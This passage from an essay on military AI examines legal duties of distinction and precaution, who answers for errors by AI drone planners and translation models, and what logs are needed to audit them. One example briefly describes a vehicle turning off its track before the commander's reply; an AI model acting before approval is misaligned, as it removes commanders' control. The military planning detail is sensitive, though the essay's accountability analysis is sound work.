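The laws of war place duties on people and states, so software cannot take over those duties. The duty of distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects, which requires telling them apart from civilians and civilian objects. The duty of precaution means taking care before and during an attack. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places most of this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that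 limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts distinction and feasible precautions as binding.

An unarmed search is not an attack, so most of these rules don't apply to it directly. But Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which could include flying a drone low over the village.

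Once what the drones find is sent to the artillery, the officer who authorises fire has the clearest duty to verify it. If a second picture of the long shape beside the barn would take three minutes and the launcher shows no sign of firing, taking it is surely feasible. The people who prepare the target, probably including the analyst, also share in planning the attack. It is less clear whether the duty extends to the officer who drew the search area. That officer may have wanted only to know whether the crossing was safe, but could easily have foreseen that the guns would fire at whatever the drones found.

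With the searching munition, launch is the last moment when a person can verify anything. That person cannot confirm that a particular vehicle is a launcher, because the munition has not found one yet. They have to judge the whole search area instead, including whether timber lorries use the tracks and how well the munition tells them from launchers. That judgement goes out of date as the munition searches. If the search lasts 20 minutes, a lorry that was absent at launch may have arrived by the time the munition attacks. A shorter search in a smaller area makes the judgement more reliable, which matters even more if jamming might prevent a recall.

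### Who answers for an error

Suppose a valley drone flies over the village it was supposed to avoid. The cause may lie in the translation, the map, the weights or the approval, and the people at fault will differ:

| Where the error was | Who may be at fault | What the log must record |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: the model chose the wrong Novo Selo | The developer, if such mistakes were known and nothing flagged them; the staff officer, if the read-back clearly showed the wrong place | The original words or recording, the model's version, the specification and the read-back as displayed |
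| Map: the village outline was old and omitted new houses | Whoever supplied or loaded the map, or ignored a warning about its age | The map file, its date, its known gaps and any warnings |
| Weights: the village had a weight of zero | The person who set it, and the designer who made a prohibition adjustable | Every weight, who last changed it, and the scores of the rejected plans |
| Approval: the officer missed a route drawn across the rooftops | The officer, or whoever gave the officer a dozen requests at once | The exact screen, how long it was open, other requests waiting, and whether the officer approved or a window expired |

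More than one person may be at fault, and sometimes nobody is. For example, the commander may have used a name that everybody in the battalion understood, the model may have passed every test, and the officer may have checked a map on which both villages looked plausible.

Some writers see a "responsibility gap" in such cases. Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a machine. They are right about the chain, so an investigator will always find people who took part, but none of them may have done enough wrong to deserve blame.

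An army can still decide in advance who must answer for the result by explaining it, helping to put it right and changing the procedure. The commander is the obvious choice, since Australian doctrine, as quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, lists accountability among the things a commander has. But the battalion commander didn't choose the planner and can't inspect its code, so someone who chose it should answer alongside them. For an autonomous weapon, the directive's senior reviews at least identify the officials who approved it. An unarmed planner needs no such review, so the army should require a named official to sign for its known error rates before units receive it.

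Assigning blame and explaining what happened both depend on good records. An entry such as "plan approved, 14:07" shows only that somebody pressed a button. A useful log would let an investigator rerun the planner and get the same plan, so it needs to include the software versions, the specification, the weather data and the elevation model. If the planner uses randomness, as SPARTEN did, the log also needs the random seed. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the log has to include the answer it gave.

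In the story of the wounded soldier, the log should record separately when the vehicle sent its message, when it turned off the track, when the message arrived and when the commander replied. If the log recorded only the detour and the commander's approval, a reader would probably assume that the approval came first. The log should also record refusals and aborted flights, because a reviewer who has never refused a plan may not be reading the plans.

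Existing rules cover part of this. The directive requires auditable data sources only for weapon systems, but it quotes the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for traceable methods and data in AI generally. Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has also required software teams to record the models, versions and important datasets they use to generate or test software with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Humans must review and approve anything AI-generated that affects safety.

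That instruction concerns software development, and its author presumably didn't have missions in mind. But a language model that writes a new program for each search also generates code, and fully reviewing that code would take much longer than the five minutes before launch. That is another reason to have the model fill in fields for a planner that engineers have already reviewed.

A complete log is also useful to the enemy. If a drone carries the full specification and crashes in the valley, its memory could reveal the river crossing that the search was meant to protect. The drone should store only the data needed for flying and for reviewing its actions later, while the ground control station keeps the reason for the mission and the record of who approved it.
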